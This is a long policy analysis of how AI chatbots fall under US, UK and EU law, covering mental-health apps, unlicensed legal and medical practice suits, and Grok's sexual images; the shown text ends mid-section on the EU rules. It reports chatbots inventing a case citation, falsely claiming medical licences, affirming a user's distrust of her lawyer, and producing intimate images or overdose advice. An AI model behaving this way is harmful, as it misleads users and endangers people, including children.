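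Slingshot AI chose these examples, so they do not show how often either program handles such conversations well, but they illustrate why Ash is hard to categorise. The company argues that Ash should stay under the wellness rules because it is cautious with clinical problems, but recognising a compulsion or a suicide risk is close to what a clinician does. Under a functional test, the safer of the two chatbots might therefore look more like a medical device than the other.

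The company also reports that 72% of users in a ten-week study felt less lonely. It mentions no comparison group in its slides, so some of those users might have improved anyway. An FDA reviewer would probably have asked for a comparison group, but a wellness app does not need FDA approval.

Makers of general chatbots take the remaining route and make no therapeutic claim. In another of Slingshot AI's examples, a user asks a general chatbot whether it can act like a therapist. It says yes, adds that it is not licensed, and offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and help with drafting a safety plan. Anyone who acted on this answer would be getting mental health recommendations from software, and the FDA says that providing such recommendations makes software a device. But the definition still depends on what the maker intends, and the maker can say that it sells a general assistant.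 Families and others have instead gone to court over deaths and unlicensed practice.

### The cost of admitting a medical purpose

These three routes suggest that the rules put makers at a disadvantage for being open about what their chatbots treat. Suppose three chatbots teach the same exercise to the same depressed woman. The maker that says its chatbot treats depression has to pay for studies and wait for a decision. The maker that says "low moods happen to everyone" may have no duties under the device rules, and the maker that doesn't mention mood has none. This argument is consistent with Darcy's account of Woebot and with the fact that no AI device for mental health has been authorised.

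But some makers can admit a medical purpose without facing the full rules. The FDA's published list of software for which it does not intend to enforce them includes "Skill of the Day" apps for people with diagnosed depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Makers that offer treatment itself do face the full rules, but they can advertise a treatment and may be able to bill Medicare for it.

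Asking for evidence is reasonable, because a depressed customer has little other way to tell an effective treatment from a pleasant conversation. The federal regulation on computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders requires clinical data showing that the therapy works when the program delivers it. Some makers of programs that don't use AI have met the FDA's requirements, but only a few.

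The maker of an open-ended chatbot has a harder task, because it has to show that unscripted conversations will be safe. Outside mental health, the FDA has cleared UpDoc's AI app for people with diabetes, but only for a narrow use. An evaluator of diabetes treatment can measure something definite, such as blood sugar, but has no equivalent measure for a conversation about a failing marriage.

The argument is therefore strongest for AI chatbots that offer treatment, and it best supports giving more duties to the makers of wellness chatbots and general assistants. The law could require these products to detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis line without first requiring proof that they cure depression. US device law has no such intermediate tier for software it doesn't cover.

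### Illinois bans AI therapy

Some states have acted before the FDA. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) links the choice of topic for the November meeting partly to growing attention in several states, including Illinois. In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. Nevada had passed a similar ban in June.

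The duties in Illinois's Act depend on whether a service counts as therapy, a different category from the FDA's. The Act defines therapy as a service to diagnose, treat "or improve" a person's mental health, so a maker cannot rely on avoiding the names of diseases to stay outside it. Self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy are exempt, but it is unclear whether a chatbot that replies to each user individually counts as such material. An app that is a wellness product under federal law may therefore be providing therapy illegally in Illinois.

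According to the Associated Press, people who downloaded Slingshot AI's app Ash in Illinois saw a message urging them to write to their legislators. The company argued that the law had banned apps like Ash but left unregulated chatbots, which legislators had meant to control, free to cause harm.

The company has a point, because an app marketed for mental wellbeing is easy for an inspector to find, and if it leaves the state, some of its users will probably take the same problems to a general chatbot with fewer safeguards. But the Act does not exempt general chatbots by name, and Illinois could argue that a chatbot provides therapy when it leads a user through cognitive behavioural therapy. The company's objection is also as good a reason to regulate general chatbots as to exempt Ash.

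### The British test for mental health software

The MHRA's test has two parts, medical purpose and functionality. An AI coach, an AI companion and an AI therapist all pass the functionality part, so calling an AI therapist a companion makes no difference unless the new name reflects a different purpose.

Besides the maker's wording and how people use the app, the MHRA looks for standard questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which scores the severity of depression from nine answers. If people can keep using the app whatever their score, the MHRA takes this as a sign that the app is for people with a clinical condition.

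This approach is stricter than the American one in some respects. The MHRA says a product to reduce stress in people with epilepsy has a medical purpose, because its users have a diagnosed condition. The FDA's wellness policy, by contrast, covers software that teaches relaxation to help people live well with migraine.

Developers that admit a medical purpose can nevertheless face lighter requirements in Great Britain. A chatbot that treats people without diagnosing them would normally be in Class I and need no outside review. If it also tells members of the public what condition they may have, even an indicative diagnosis may put it in Class IIa. But many app stores treat the United Kingdom as one market, so the MHRA warns that apps sold through them must also meet the EU rules that apply in Northern Ireland. Those rules normally require an outside review of treatment software. The consumer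 apps that would gain most from the lighter British requirements may therefore be unable to avoid outside review.

### Kim's case against the device category

Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the FDA should not regulate AI as a device at all. He traces what he considers a mistake to the agency's decision in the 1980s to regulate software as a device. Vincent Brannigan, a professor who opposed that decision, told a congressional hearing in 1986 that FDA staff seemed to regard software as "some kind of new bedpan".

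Kim considers AI a worse fit than ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software piece by piece for a known purpose, so a reviewer can read the code and check what each part does. A machine-learning model's function comes from its training data. Engineers have used the same basic design to recognise speech and to classify neutrino collisions, and two models with identical designs can perform differently. A reviewer can therefore learn very little about whether a model is safe by comparing designs.

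Yet device review relies heavily on comparison. Under the 510(k) procedure, a maker can bring a device to market by showing it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Kim counts 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices, or 96%, that took this route. The approval of one program that uses AI to assess breast density rests on a chain of older devices, some of which had no AI. Kim also cites a review of 86 AI systems for reading medical images, 70 of which did worse on data from outside the set used to develop them. About half lost five percentage points of accuracy or less, but a few lost more than twenty.

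Kim considers moving AI to the FDA's drug centre. Scientists often cannot trace how a drug works through the body, so they test it on people, and he thinks AI needs the same kind of testing. He admits the drug centre lacks expertise in AI and would struggle with frequent software updates. In the long run he prefers a new FDA centre for medical AI, although staff cuts in 2025 make creating it less likely to be a priority.

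Device law can already require the testing Kim wants. Class III devices normally need clinical evidence before sale, and the regulation on computerised behavioural therapy requires clinical data for Class II devices. Kim also proposes a smaller reform that would keep AI in the device category. A new AI device would have to perform at least as well as the older device it is compared with, on recent data that its maker had not used in training. This would address much of his complaint about 510(k). His charge that the FDA rubber-stamps AI fits radiology better than mental health, where the agency had authorised no AI devices by November 2025.

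Reclassifying AI as a drug would not bring Ash or the general chatbots under oversight either. The legal definition of a drug, like that of a device, depends on whether the maker intends the product to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A new centre could regulate them only if Congress gave it authority based on what a chatbot does or how people use it.

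## Chatbots that give legal, medical and financial advice

Illinois's ban on AI therapy is a licensing law, which regulates people, whereas device law regulates products. A state prohibits practising law or medicine without a licence, licenses applicants who pass its exams and character checks, and can revoke the licences of those who fail to meet its standards. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) describes the purpose of licensing as preserving professional standards and protecting the public from abuse and fraud.

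Professional licensing laws generally restrict advice but not information. Anyone may publish a guide to eviction law or a leaflet on the symptoms of shingles, but a person normally needs a licence to review a tenant's lease for a fee and tell her to stop paying rent, or to diagnose a patient's rash. This distinction was workable when tailoring an answer to someone's situation took an expert's time. A chatbot can do it for anyone at almost no cost, and it has no licence for the state to revoke if the answer is bad.

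### Quicken Family Lawyer

Texas dealt with an early version of this problem in the 1990s. Quicken Family Lawyer was a consumer program for making wills, contracts and similar documents. According to PastPaperHero's case summary, *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc.*, the program asked users questions, chose forms based on their answers and produced a completed document. When customers first opened it, a notice advised them to consult an attorney. A committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court to stop unlicensed legal practice sued the publisher, Parsons Technology.

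Texas was unusually strict. In 1992, one of its appeals courts held that even a non-lawyer's printed manual on wills was unlicensed practice of law. Florida let non-lawyers sell legal forms with general instructions and prohibited only tailored advice, according to Docupletion Forms' *Scriveners in Cyberspace*.

On 22 January 1999, federal judge Barefoot Sanders ruled against Parsons. According to Casebriefs, another case summary, his main reason was that even advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill and knowledge, so it counts as practising law. Sanders then banned the sale of the program in Texas.

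The state legislature undid the result within about five months. *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* (Fifth Circuit, 1999) quotes the amendment, under which the practice of law does not include designing or selling computer software if the product states "clearly and conspicuously" that it is "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". On 29 June the appeals court cancelled the ban because of the new law, without deciding whether Sanders had read the old one correctly.

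House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), an analysis for members of the Texas House, records most of the arguments now made about chatbots. Supporters of the exemption said that many people could not afford a lawyer and that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help materials. Opponents said that a program that weighs a customer's facts and gives an opinion should need the same licence as a lawyer. They added that a client with an incompetent lawyer can complain to the state bar, while a customer with a faulty program has nowhere to complain. Some also thought the proposed warning was too weak, because the rest of the packaging could still promise to replace an attorney.

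The legislature settled the legal category quickly, while the program was still a current product, and everyone then knew what a publisher had to do. But the program had already advised its users to consult an attorney, so the reform required little that Parsons was not already doing, and it added no check on whether the documents were correct.

TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases* shows that the exemption is still in force. A lawyer could have read every form in Quicken Family Lawyer before it went on sale, but no lawyer could read all of a chatbot's answers in advance. Still, the exemption covers "computer software" in general, so a chatbot's maker could probably rely on it in Texas if the chatbot's notice were conspicuous enough, which a sentence deep in the terms of service might not be.

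### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Illinois has no equivalent ruling on chatbots yet. On 4 March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, accusing it of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT.

According to the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre settled a dispute with the insurer over disability benefits in January 2024 and gave up any further claim. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her it was closed for good. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied it, writing that her "second thoughts" were not a valid reason.

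Dela Torre then added the insurer to a second lawsuit. By March 2026 she had filed 44 motions and similar papers in that case, and 14 separate requests for the court to accept certain facts as established. Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted or helped to draft all of them. One paper cited a decision called *Carr v. Gateway* with a reference that leads to different cases. When asked about the decision, ChatGPT summarised it and gave the same false reference.

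The insurer claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break her settlement, helped her abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company's filing argues ChatGPT is not a person and uses no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a research aid that improves access to the courts, and says users agree not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice. It also says Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool in doing so.

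Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's help with legal work while describing the program as merely predicting words. This seems a little harsh, because a book of court forms also improves access to the courts without having any legal skill. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person seems weaker, because the defendant is OpenAI itself. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for ChatGPT and its training.

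Part of the difficulty is the statute the insurer chose. Illinois has had a law since 1917 that prohibits corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. Nippon Life relied instead on a law from the 1800s that prohibits unlicensed persons from practising law. If OpenAI wins because the older law was written for individuals, the ruling may not settle how the 1917 law applies to AI companies.

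The insurer, as Dela Torre's opponent, is also an odd party to enforce a licensing law. In an 1841 case that Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court explained the licence requirement as protecting the litigant from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Here the litigant is Dela Torre, and she has not sued OpenAI. She told a court that ChatGPT was a tool for people like her, who have no lawyer.

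Even so, the case shows why lawyers are licensed. The licensed lawyer gave Dela Torre unwelcome advice that turned out to be right. If the lawyer had filed dozens of hopeless motions instead, he would have risked court sanctions and his career. Mixon, a court attorney in California, writes in *The practice nobody licensed* (2026) that if nobody is responsible when AI practises law, "we might be abolishing our profession".

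OpenAI has moved some of the responsibility to its customers. According to the complaint, the company changed its policies on 29 October 2025 to prohibit them from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. It is unclear how this applies to a tenant who asks about her own lease, since she is not advising anyone else. A rule for users also does not prevent the chatbot from answering her.

The judge had not ruled by October 2026, seven months after Nippon Life sued and more than twenty months after Dela Torre filed her motion to reopen the settled case.

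### Pennsylvania v. Character.AI

Pennsylvania's case is simpler in one respect, because a regulator brought it. On 1 May 2026, the state's medical board asked a court to stop Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, from practising medicine unlawfully. The board can seek such an order without showing that anyone was hurt, under the law quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). The law also covers an attempt "to offer to practice" medicine.

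Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Users have created more than 18 million of them, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026). Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026) reports that a state investigator opened an account and found a character called "Emilie", whose profile described it as a "doctor of psychiatry". A false Pennsylvania licence number is a key part of the state's argument in its lawsuit against the developer.

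Chatbots from several companies make such claims. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, describes a test in which a reporter gave lists of symptoms to popular companion and role-play chatbots and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. In some cases the reporter had written the description that made the character a doctor, so the test is better evidence that these services allow such claims than of how often ordinary users encounter them.

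Character.AI's most natural defence is that its characters are fiction, and its chats have carried notices saying so. It can also point out that users write most of the characters, although its own model produces the replies. But users can easily discount a general notice when the character insists it is qualified. Britain's medical device regulator takes a similar view of disclaimers that contradict a maker's own medical claims.

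Freedom of speech is another possible defence, since a chatbot's only output is words. A federal appeals court weakened that argument in August 2026, when it upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a New Jersey licence to consult patients there by video or phone. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that the court saw the rule as part of a centuries-old tradition and did not apply the strictest test for limits on speech. But the decision concerned human doctors and does not bind Pennsylvania's state courts.

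The medical board's case relies heavily on what Emilie claimed to be. That makes it easier to win than a case about whether discussing symptoms is medicine, but a narrow victory might change little, because the company could delete the word "doctor" and block licence numbers while its characters went on suggesting diagnoses. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration has asked for an order against both giving medical advice and posing as a professional. The case still appears to be pending.

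### Financial advice

Financial regulators license firms as well as individuals, so it matters less in finance that software is not a person. Robo-advisers, which manage savings by algorithm, register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as other investment advisers do. It is less clear whether the maker of a general chatbot is an investment adviser.

After Christopher Lowe's criminal convictions, his advisory firm lost its registration, but he went on selling newsletters that recommended shares. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 excludes genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covered newsletters like Lowe's as long as they stayed impersonal. His subscribers all received the same recommendations, whatever their savings or needs.

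A chatbot that asks about a customer's age, income and debts before naming three funds does not give impersonal advice, and it has no regular circulation either. Its maker probably has a stronger argument that the company is not in the business of advising on investments, because customers pay for a general assistant. Makers of general chatbots use much the same argument to stay outside medical device law.

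In Britain, the boundary between guidance and regulated advice depends on the product as well as the customer. An unauthorised firm may explain how pensions and funds work, but generally may not advise people on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is 35, has no debts and keeps all her savings in cash. If the chatbot suggests that she hold more shares, it has probably stayed within guidance, because it has named no particular investment, even though the suggestion is closely tailored to her. If it says that a named fund is a good buy, it may have given regulated advice, even if it would give everyone the same answer.

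Whether an adviser is authorised matters most when something goes wrong. Customers of an authorised British firm can complain about bad advice to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, but the service generally cannot consider complaints from people who lose money by following an unauthorised chatbot.

### Ban, exempt or authorise

States have been most willing to ban chatbots where the advice is most sensitive. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A New York bill, described in *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, would instead bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue. This narrower ban would deprive users of almost nothing, since nobody benefits from wrongly believing that a chatbot is licensed.

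They would lose much more from a ban on tailored advice. A tenant with an eviction notice can find the housing code online, but without the tailored advice a lawyer would give, she may not know which section applies to her or that she has only days to respond.

An exemption keeps that help available. Japan is considering one way to provide it. The government plans to adjust its rules so that the ban on unlicensed legal and tax work does not hold back AI services, according to the South Korean news report *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (정, 2026). It aims to settle the principles by the end of 2026. The Texas exemption depends on a disclaimer, which is cheap and clear but gives a maker no reason to improve the advice once the notice is on the screen.

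England has authorised AI-based firms, so that an identifiable professional answers for the work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced on 6 May 2025 (San Miguel, 2025, *Authorising the Algorithm*) that it had authorised Garfield.Law, its first purely AI-based law firm. Garfield guides businesses through small claims for unpaid debts, up to the trial. It handles debts of no more than £10,000 (Legal Futures, *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*).

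The SRA checked how the firm would control the quality of its work and protect clients' information. Garfield needs the client's approval before each step and cannot propose case law, a restriction that would have prevented the *Carr v. Gateway* citation. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* reports that named solicitors remain accountable, which gives the regulator somebody to discipline. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, welcomed the prospect of cheaper services but insisted on safeguards, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025).

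In February 2026 the SRA authorised another such firm, LawFairy, which analyses eligibility for visas and citizenship. Thomas (2026) says in *Future of law* that no other country has taken this approach. The approach is also less necessary in England than it would be in Illinois, because most English legal advice outside immigration needs no licence. The restrictions cover specific work, such as conducting a court case for somebody else. ChatGPT can therefore comment on an English lease without authorisation, but a firm that takes on more of the client's case may need it.

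People who would otherwise have no help have the most to gain from chatbots. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. This indicates strong demand, but it doesn't show whether the filings were any good. Dela Torre is a poor example of someone with no other help, because she had lawyers and dismissed them. Her case is better evidence of the burden on others. Nippon Life says it spent about $300,000 responding, and judges had to deal with every motion.

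Authorisation offers the best protection of the three, but it suits narrow services. The SRA could inspect Garfield's process because the firm handles one kind of claim in one court system. A general chatbot may receive questions about a Texas will, a rash and a pension from the same user. A solicitor could hardly accept personal responsibility for all its legal answers, and if its maker restricted it to questions a professional could supervise, it would no longer be a general chatbot.

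## Grok's images and the scope of the UK Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services based on what they do, such as letting people share posts or search the web, so the disclaimers that help keep general chatbots outside device and licensing law make little difference. Yet in early 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, found that it could not investigate one version of the chatbot Grok for creating illegal sexual images.

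### The Act's three kinds of service

User-to-user services let people share content with each other. *The Online Safety Act*, a parliamentary briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), gives social media, forums and dating apps as examples. Search services include Google and Bing. Part 3 of the Act requires both kinds of service to reduce the risk of illegal content and protect children from harmful material. Part 5 covers services that publish pornographic content themselves, whose main duty is to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks.

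A chatbot can belong to any of these categories or to none. According to Ofcom (2026), the Act does not cover a chatbot at all if it meets all three of these conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users.
- It does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

A chatbot that fails one condition comes under the Act, but much of what it produces may still fall outside. The Part 3 duties apply only to content that users share with each other or encounter through search results. For example, a chatbot might search the web, make pictures and have a public gallery where users post them. The Act would treat its outputs differently:

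| Output | Category | Provider's main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A picture that a user posts in the gallery | User-generated content | Reduce the risk of illegal content, remove it quickly and protect children |
| A web page that the chatbot finds and displays | Search content | Reduce the risk of illegal content in results and protect children |
| A pornographic picture that only one user sees | Pornographic content | Check that the user is an adult |
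| Advice about self-harm in a private chat, without a web search | None | None |

Even the search category is less certain than it looks. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, points out that the Act defines search results as a response to a request "made by the user". If a chatbot decides for itself to look something up, the user may not have made one. (The EU has its own rules, under which ChatGPT became the first chatbot with stricter duties in August 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*.)

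A maker can influence its chatbot's category under the Act by choosing which functions to offer. It has no duties under the Act for a companion chatbot with no web search, no sharing between users and no pornography, however risky the chatbot's private conversations are.

### One image, two routes

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People could use it through an account on his social network, X, or as a standalone service. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, reports emerged in late 2025 that users were getting Grok to "undress" photographs of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 3 February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images.

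Suppose a man on X asks Grok to edit a photograph of a colleague so that she appears undressed. If the picture appears in a public post, the Act counts it as user-generated content and treats it just like a picture that a person made, as the law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*.

X therefore has several duties, which Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out. Since March 2025, it has had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to stop users from encountering intimate image abuse, and remove such images swiftly once it knows about them. Since July 2025, it has also had to keep children from seeing the picture if it is pornographic. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block the site.

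If the man makes the same picture in the standalone app and keeps it on his phone, xAI has no Part 3 duties for it, because no other user encounters it in the app and it did not come from Grok's web search. If the picture is pornographic, xAI must check that the man is an adult, but that check does not protect his colleague. If he later posts the picture on X, X's duties apply to the post, but xAI still has no Part 3 duty for creating the picture.

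Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, and on 6 February, during the scandal, it also became a crime to create or request one. Even possessing a sexual image of a child was already illegal. The criminal law therefore came to prohibit the man's request, but the Online Safety Act did not require xAI to make Grok refuse it.

### What ministers and Ofcom knew

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT, but Rei-Anderson says that it mainly reflects concerns from before such chatbots. Ofcom addressed chatbots in an open letter in November 2024, after reports of suicides connected with them. Ofcom said that a site is a user-to-user service if people can create their own chatbots there and make them available to others, and that anything these chatbots produce is user-generated content.

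Rei-Anderson questions that last claim because the Act's illegal content duties cover only what other users may encounter, and a conversation with a chatbot that somebody else designed usually stays private. He also finds the letter's tone more expansive than that of Ofcom's February 2026 statement.

Members of the House of Lords described the gap in late 2025, before Ofcom contacted X. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Viscount Colville named Replika, a companion chatbot that 2% of children aged nine to 17 said they had used. He had been advised that Replika was not a user-to-user service because its replies go to one user, who cannot share them with another through the service. He also said that Ofcom's chief executive had told a committee that the Act covered chatbots, whereas an Ofcom paper said its search rules applied to only some AI search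 tools.

Lord Hanson, the minister replying, said many chatbots were covered. When Colville raised Replika again, Hanson promised to "take away those comments". On 3 December the technology secretary told MPs the government would look at how to regulate chatbots. Ministers therefore knew about the problem at least a month before Ofcom contacted X about Grok, and Ofcom had been considering chatbots for more than a year.

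Hanson and Levitt (2026) later acknowledged, in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, that the Act has an "uneven application" to generative AI and that some services "remain unregulated".

### The power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026

After the scandal, the government announced its plan in February and proposed an amendment on 2 March. The amendment became law on 29 April, less than four months after Ofcom opened its investigation. Now section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it gives a minister the power to amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, but does not itself place any duties on chatbot makers.

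Until ministers make regulations under the new Act, xAI has no new duty that Ofcom could enforce if the standalone Grok creates another illegal image. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) missed this, reporting that the Act means chatbots such as Grok "are required to protect users from illegal content". *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is more accurate in saying that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

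Ministers can use the power to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, and from people using AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". These are crimes, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse, against which the Online Safety Act already requires services to act proactively. Within those purposes, the power is broad. Regulations could:

- change the definitions of regulated services to include chatbots
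- give chatbot makers duties like those of social media and search companies
- let Ofcom demand information from them, charge them fees and fine them
- exempt some kinds of AI service, or set a threshold below which the duties do not apply
- cover services based abroad that have links with the UK

They could not change the Online Safety Act's definition of "harm".

The power does not cover harmful conversations that are legal and do not help anybody commit a priority offence. Colville's main worry about Replika was that it affirms whatever a child says, which can draw an anxious child further into a harmful idea. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the power could cover some of the worst conversations, but flattery and emotional dependence are not crimes. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, passed on the same day, lets ministers restrict children's access to online services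 or particular features. The government has consulted on using such restrictions for chatbots, but they would not help vulnerable adults.

The House of Lords had backed a tougher approach, voting on 18 March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain harmful content, punishable by up to five years in prison, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). For users under 18, the offence would have extended to legal material such as content that encourages eating disorders. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. The offences Osborne Clarke describes in the final Act are narrower, covering tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. They target specially adapted models and "nudification" apps, so it is less clear how they would apply to a general assistant like Grok.

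The UK government had a reasonable case for taking a power before writing detailed duties. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) says that ministers could not write those duties until they had consulted and gathered evidence about which measures work, and that a power would let them "move quickly" without waiting for another suitable bill.

Ministers do not seem to have used the power by early December 2026, seven months later. In a September statement to MPs, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised legislation on nude images on children's devices but did not mention chatbots (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). On 9 November, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) still described bringing AI services into scope as a plan. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December unless they present draft regulations before then. Both Houses would have to approve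 those regulations before they became law.

### Adding chatbots to an Act about sharing

In its memorandum, the government attributes the gap to "certain technicalities" in how some chatbots operate. Rei-Anderson thinks the problem is more fundamental, because the Act mostly aims to limit the spread of harmful content. For example, a social network's risk assessment must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread. That is of little use when a man makes a picture and doesn't share it. The maker of an image generator needs to know which requests the system will refuse, and whether users can get round the refusals.

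Simply adding chatbots to the list of regulated services might therefore make xAI assess the wrong risk. Rei-Anderson also warns that a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, might have to check each model for possible illegal uses. Chatbot makers might start monitoring private conversations to show that they were looking for illegal content.

The lawyer Lauro Fava reaches a similar conclusion in Pinsent Masons' *'Tailored rules' for AI chatbots 'would add to Online Safety Act complexity'*. He expects chatbots to need their own rules, which would complicate an Act he already considers too prescriptive. He would prefer laws that set the objective and let companies decide how to meet it.

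The government agrees that chatbots need tailored duties, so the disagreement is mainly about how detailed those duties should be. Smith argues that companies and users must be able to predict what online safety law in general requires. A broad objective such as keeping users safe would give xAI little guidance. But a duty to prevent Grok from making intimate images of real people without their consent would be short and fairly clear, and would address the harm directly.

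Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* also object on constitutional grounds to ministers using such wide powers to make the change. Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations made under these powers, not amend them, so it has less control over the details than it has over a bill.

Rei-Anderson argues that the government need not rush, because privacy law already applied. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, the same day that Ofcom explained the limits of its powers. The ICO is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The ICO could therefore investigate the standalone Grok even though it fell outside an important part of the Online Safety Act.

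Data protection law works well for the Grok images because they use photographs of identifiable people. It works less well for the chatbot that Colville said had given a supposed 13-year-old a list of pills for an overdose, because the harm came from the advice rather than the misuse of anyone's data. It is unclear whether UK product liability law covers such software. A privacy investigation also examines what a company has already done, whereas the Online Safety Act would make the company assess the risk in advance.

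### The investigation into X

Ofcom can pursue its case against X under its existing powers, because X is plainly a user-to-user service. In February 2026 Ofcom announced that its researchers would audit X and Grok using their own test accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

In an update on 14 October, Ofcom said some accounts without verified ages could still access pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the question of whether X had met its duties to protect children, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. After nine months, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. X would be entitled to respond to such a decision before Ofcom made a final one. Ofcom hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

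An unclear category cannot explain this delay. Ofcom has to gather evidence and give X a fair hearing, and it warned in February that such investigations typically take months. Some people who shaped the Act also think that Ofcom is too cautious. Jeremy Wright, who was culture secretary when the government drew up its original online safety proposals, said of online safety generally that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take", according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Ofcom might have finished investigating X by now if it had been bolder, but it would still have had no Part 3 duties to enforce over the images that people made privately in the Grok app.

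## ChatGPT as a search engine under the EU Digital Services Act

Legislators wrote the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's counterpart to the Online Safety Act, before ChatGPT existed and mainly for services that carry other people's content. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, put ChatGPT in the law's strictest tier by treating it as a very large search engine. The Commission needed no new legislation, but it took ten months to act after OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT was far above the size threshold, and its decision may not cover ordinary conversations with the chatbot.

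### The Act's categories and the 45 million threshold

The DSA covers three categories of "intermediary services", which carry or store information for their users (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026, *Between search and platform*). A "mere conduit", such as an internet provider, passes information along. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery, and a hosting service stores what users give it. An online platform, such as a social network or a marketplace, is a hosting service that also shows its users' material to the public.

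Search engines are intermediary services too, but the Act doesn't say which of the three categories they belong to. EU governments had wanted to list them separately, but the final text doesn't, so even Google Search's category is unsettled.

Article 3(j) of the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject, in the form of a keyword, phrase, spoken request "or other input". The service returns results "in any format" in which people can find information related to what they asked for. The definition depends on what a service does, so OpenAI could not avoid it by calling ChatGPT an assistant.

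All search engines and platforms have some general duties. If a service averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, the Commission can designate it as "very large". The service then has much heavier duties, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

### Ten months above the threshold

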